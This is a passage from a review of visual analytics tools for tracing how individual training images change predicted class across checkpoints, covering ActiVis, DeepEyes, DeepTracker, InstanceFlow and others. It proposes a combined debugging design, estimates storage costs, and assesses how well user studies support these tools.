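The map doesn't show which feature caused a dot to move. Suppose one car's activation on the boxy feature rises by 1, and that feature has a weight of −0.9 on the Auto-minus-Truck score. Another car's activation on the wheel feature falls by 3, with a weight of 0.3. Both scores fall by 0.9, and both dots may cross the same border. The distance a dot moves is also only a rough guide to how much its neighbours in the original 512 dimensions changed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between that distance and the number of neighbours an image kept was −0.46 for training images and −0.50 for test images, where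 −1 would be perfect.

*Temporality Spatialization* (2022) presents a successor, TimeVis, which shows more accurately how images move. *NeuroMapper* (2022) lets users compare layers as well as epochs, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-50. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) describes M-PHATE, which maps neurons instead of images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, neurons that responded most to the same digit gradually moved closer together.

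*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) covers a wider range of data. It collects data during training and lets users move from a group of models down to a single neuron. Pointing at one image in a scatterplot highlights it in every other chart, so a user can follow it across layers or models.

| Tool | Predictions for each example | Features | Time | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | Final class | Neuron activations | After training only | From an example or group to its activations |
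| DeepEyes | No | Filter activations | Live, during training | From a patch to the filters it activates |
| DeepTracker | Right or wrong | Changes in filter weights | Every 1,600 steps | Between filters and classes that changed together |
| InstanceFlow | Predicted class | No | Every epoch | No link to features |
| DeepVisualInsight | Position among class regions | Whole layer only | Epoch by epoch | From an example to its neighbours |
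| NeuroMapper | Position only | Whole layers only | Epoch by epoch | Between an example's positions over time |
| M-PHATE | No | Neurons | Epoch by epoch | From a neuron to the digit that activates it most |
| iNNspector | Class probabilities | Neuron activations and weights | Data logged during training | Between charts of the same example |
| ConceptEvo | No | Neurons | Chosen epochs | From a neuron's change to a class |

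### A design for a combined tool

These tools and the methods for matching and testing features provide most of the parts for a combined tool. The sequence below combines those published parts into one design, which nobody has tested as a whole.

1. Filter the trajectories. InstanceFlow already accepts regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With A for Auto and T for Truck, the pattern `A{3,}T{3,}` finds cars with at least three Autos in a row followed directly by at least three Trucks.
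2. Choose the checkpoints just before and after the change. DeepTracker's rules can show whether many other cars changed at the same time. If the checkpoints are too far apart, the developer can restart from the earlier one with the same random seed and data order, and save more often.
3. Match the features between the two checkpoints and rank them by how much their contribution to the car's score changed. Ranking by activation alone could be misleading, because a feature's contribution can also change through its weight, as the wheel feature's did in the earlier invented example.
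4. Look at images that activate the top features strongly and moderately at each checkpoint, and at where each feature is active in the car. Real photographs should come first, because people predict a channel's responses better from them than from optimised images.
5. Remove the leading feature from the later network and see whether the car returns to Auto. Do the same for cars that never changed class, and with randomly chosen features of similar activation.

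The first four steps greatly reduce the work in the last one. Removing each of 512 channels at each of 100 checkpoints would take 51,200 runs through the dataset. Testing five features at two checkpoints takes ten runs, each with perhaps 100 images.

### What to store

The same selection also reduces storage. The table shows the storage needed for 50,000 images, 100 checkpoints and one layer of 512 channels, at four bytes per logit or activation.

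| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Predicted class, at one byte | 5 MB |
| All ten logits | 200 MB |
| One average activation per channel | 10 GB |
| An 8 by 8 grid of activations per channel | 655 GB |
| The same grids for 100 selected images | 1.3 GB |

The predicted classes take up about 131,000 times less space than the full grids, so it makes sense to use trajectories to decide which images to examine more closely. A developer who saves the checkpoints and logits can wait until after training to choose the images and compute their grids. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, 100 checkpoints take up about 4.5 GB.

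But images chosen for an unusual history are not a fair sample of their class. For example, InstanceFlow's table by default shows only images that the network got wrong at least once. That hides the old cars that the network always got right, which are needed for comparison.

Suppose the boxy feature's activation rose by an average of 1.0 for the cars that moved to Truck and 0.9 for the cars that stayed in Auto. The rise alone doesn't explain why only some cars moved. Those that moved may have had smaller margins to begin with, so a similar change was enough to push them over the border. The tool should therefore also show cars that stayed in Auto and had similar margins before the change.

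Searching for the largest change also tends to exaggerate it. With 512 features to choose from, the one that changed most for a few selected cars may rank first partly by chance. The developer could choose the feature using half of the cars and measure its effect on the other half. These comparison images need activations too, so the 1.3 GB would be closer to 2.6 GB.

### When the display gets crowded

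People may be unable to read the data for 100 images even when it has been saved. Pühringer and colleagues put the limits of their detailed view at about 100 selected images and 15 classes. With $n$ classes, up to $n^2$ bands can run from one epoch to the next, counting those for images that stay in their class. The maximum is 100 bands for CIFAR-10, 225 for 15 classes and a million for ImageNet. InstanceFlow reduces the number by combining all unselected classes into "Other", but this hides moves between those classes.

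DeepEyes has a related problem, because it gives each label its own colour and people can tell only so many colours apart. DeepTracker can show dozens of classes at once by grouping those with similar error histories. Animated maps have room for tens of thousands of dots, but a viewer can't follow them all at once.

*DeepDebugger* (2023) describes a tool that deals with this by recommending images with abnormal movements or predictions, then adjusting its recommendations according to the user's feedback. Recommendations are even more useful in a tool that includes features, because 100 images, two checkpoints and 512 channels produce 102,400 average activations to look through. Showing only the ten largest changes for each image would leave 1,000 changes, and grouping cars that changed through the same feature would reduce the number of rows.

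### Better diagnoses or more confidence

User feedback on the earlier tools was mostly favourable but consisted largely of opinions. Kahng and colleagues held one-hour sessions with three Facebook engineers and data scientists, who used ActiVis on their own models. One participant noticed that very different texts produced similar activations and that some neurons were never active, and decided to change the training settings. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the change improved the model. They planned a longer study of how ActiVis affects training.

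Liu and colleagues worked with three experts while developing DeepTracker, and later showed it to about 20 people at a workshop and to another group of twelve. The response was enthusiastic, but the three experts couldn't explain some patterns even after running several tests. They also saw that the network got red mushrooms right and white or orange ones wrong, and concluded that it relied on colour. That explanation is plausible, but recolouring the mushrooms would have been a better test.

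Tests did confirm some diagnoses. DeepTracker revealed two filters whose weights never changed during training. Disabling them didn't affect accuracy, whereas disabling other filters in the same layer caused a few thousand extra errors. Pezzotti and colleagues used DeepEyes to find unnecessary filters in a digit classifier. They cut one layer from 20 filters to 10 and another from 500 to 100, and accuracy stayed at 98.2%.

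They also removed a layer from a network that detects dividing cells in images of tumours, without lowering its 95.9% accuracy. The team that built the network said it had reached the same conclusion by trial and error. These cases show that displays can help experts find parts a network doesn't need. Explaining why one image changed class is a different problem, and the gong filters show how easily a suggested cause can fail.

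*DeepDebugger* provides the strongest evidence of a benefit to users. In a study with 16 participants and two debugging tasks, its recommendations reduced the time needed by 18.1% or improved performance by 20.3%. This supports using training histories to choose which images to inspect, but it doesn't show that adding features would lead to better explanations.

The evaluations of ActiVis, DeepEyes and DeepTracker didn't compare users' explanations with a known cause, so they can't show whether the tools improved diagnoses or only made users more confident. A suitable test would use networks with planted causes, such as a digit in the corner of each photograph that usually matches the class. Each participant would see only the class trajectories, only the features, or both views linked together, and then say what caused a change and how confident they were. The linked view would be harmful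 if it made people more confident without making them right more often.
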